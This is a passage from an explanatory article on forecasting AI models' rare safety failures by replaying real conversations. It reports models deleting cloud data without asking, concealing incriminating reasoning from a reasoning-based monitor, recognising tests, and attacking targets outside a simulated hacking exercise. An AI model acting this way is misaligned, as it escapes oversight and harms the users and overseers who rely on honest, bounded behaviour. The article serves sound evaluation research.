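OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

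Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The remaining tasks may include some in which a model recognised the test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

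Evaluation awareness undermines a forecast if the model behaves differently once it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 on real traffic, replayed traffic and six groups of ordinary evaluations, including coding tests, competition mathematics and tests for scheming.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
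| A separate GPT-5.2 call, when asked, classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector in the first row mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often quizzing ChatGPT for fun or asking for help with schoolwork.

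Replayed conversations clearly look ordinary to the model. It is less clear how much test awareness distorts the other evaluations. The detector classified nearly every coding and mathematics problem as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning on them never mentioned a test of its alignment. The 26.8% is an average over 15 scheming tests and comes almost entirely from one with a rate of 44%, while eight had a rate of zero.

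According to a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models can also mention evaluations in real traffic, when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. The reply suggests that evaluation awareness was slightly lower in replayed traffic because that traffic had fewer such surprises.

A model that recognises a test could behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, although people usually worry that it will behave better. The Astra system card describes a simulated hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. The exercise overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it knows that the targets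 are fake, but the institute doesn't yet know whether it does.

In tests by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra rarely misbehaved. But it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

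Replaying real conversations can reveal only failures that happen often enough to turn up. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one appears in a sample of a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day. By the rule of three, the developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI says its current method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

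One remedy, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, is to replay more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sample. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and 90% of failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern dangerous subjects. In a million replays, the developer should expect 0.1 failures if the sample is random, but 4 or 5 if half the replays come from that 1%. The method depends on knowing which conversations are likely to produce failures, so it would help little with failures in seemingly harmless conversations, such as those about gardening.

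Another approach is to measure how close requests come to causing a failure, and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a request the model refuses a thousand times may still have a small probability, p, of producing a harmful answer. They estimate p for each test request and turn it into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

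ln(share of requests that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of requests. In terms of p, the line means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top 1 in 100,000:

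10^(−2.67) ≈ 0.2% and 10^(−1.78) ≈ 1.7%

A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no harmful answers could expect that, among 100,000 requests, the most dangerous one would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. Somebody who sent that request 60 times would probably get at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The typical error in forecasts for the most dangerous request was about fiftyfold across all the sample sizes they tried, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

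Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who does adapt breaks both assumptions. The method also assumes that ten requests are enough to reveal the shape of the extreme tail, so an unlucky test sample can distort the whole forecast. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over a millionfold increase.

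Any such forecast also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. When the model chose the most probable word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

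Sampling everything 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original's rate is then:

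20% ÷ 2,000 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 100 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will handle the same question worded differently. However, by applying extreme value theory to 30% of the reworded requests, the researchers could predict the highest risks among the other 70% quite well.

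The technique requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on ChatGPT or Claude. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering. It also inherits the mistakes of the judge that decides which answers are harmful.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Auditors and academics can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

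Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to determine which of two models misbehaves less when their rates are close.

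Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

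Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

Public conversations can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 check the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios about serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether a model's behaviour in ordinary chats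 helps predict its behaviour in those scenarios, or whether everyday faults such as poor instruction-following largely determine Petri's overall scores.

The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

An outsider who makes a forecast this way still can't find out how accurate it was. OpenAI could calculate the errors in forecasts made from WildChat because it had the real rates of misbehavior for its own models, and no other company has published a comparable check. Companies could let outsiders check their forecasts by publishing the rates they observe after each release, which wouldn't require sharing any conversations.

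### When users or models change

A forecast based on past conversations assumes that the new model's users will make each kind of request as often as the old model's users did. If 1 in 1,000 past conversations includes a risky kind of request and the new model mishandles 1% of those requests, the forecast is 1 failure per 100,000 conversations. But if a new feature makes those requests five times as common, the real rate will be 5 per 100,000, even though the simulation measured the model's behaviour correctly.

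Traffic shifts even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so shifts in traffic don't explain all of the variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but now thinks using the most recent ones might have worked better.

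Attackers will cause larger shifts in requests than ordinary users will. Once someone publishes a jailbreak for the new model, people will send requests that appear nowhere in the old conversations. A new ability can have the same effect, because people rarely ask a model to do things it obviously can't do. Replaying more old conversations won't reveal either problem, but contests and expert red-teaming might.

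These forecasts all also assume that the model stays the same after release. Developers currently fix a model's weights before they test it, and conversations with users don't change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from users. In its example, a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user then explains that they are a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to comply. After thousands of such exchanges, it refuses much less than it did in testing, even though nobody attacked it.

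The Initiative said in January 2026 that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale. It suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, retesting it automatically if it passes that limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it learns. But a model that learns from every conversation could learn to recognise the tests if it is retested often. A developer could avoid this by replaying conversations with a frozen copy, but would need a new copy and a new forecast each time the model had changed enough to matter.
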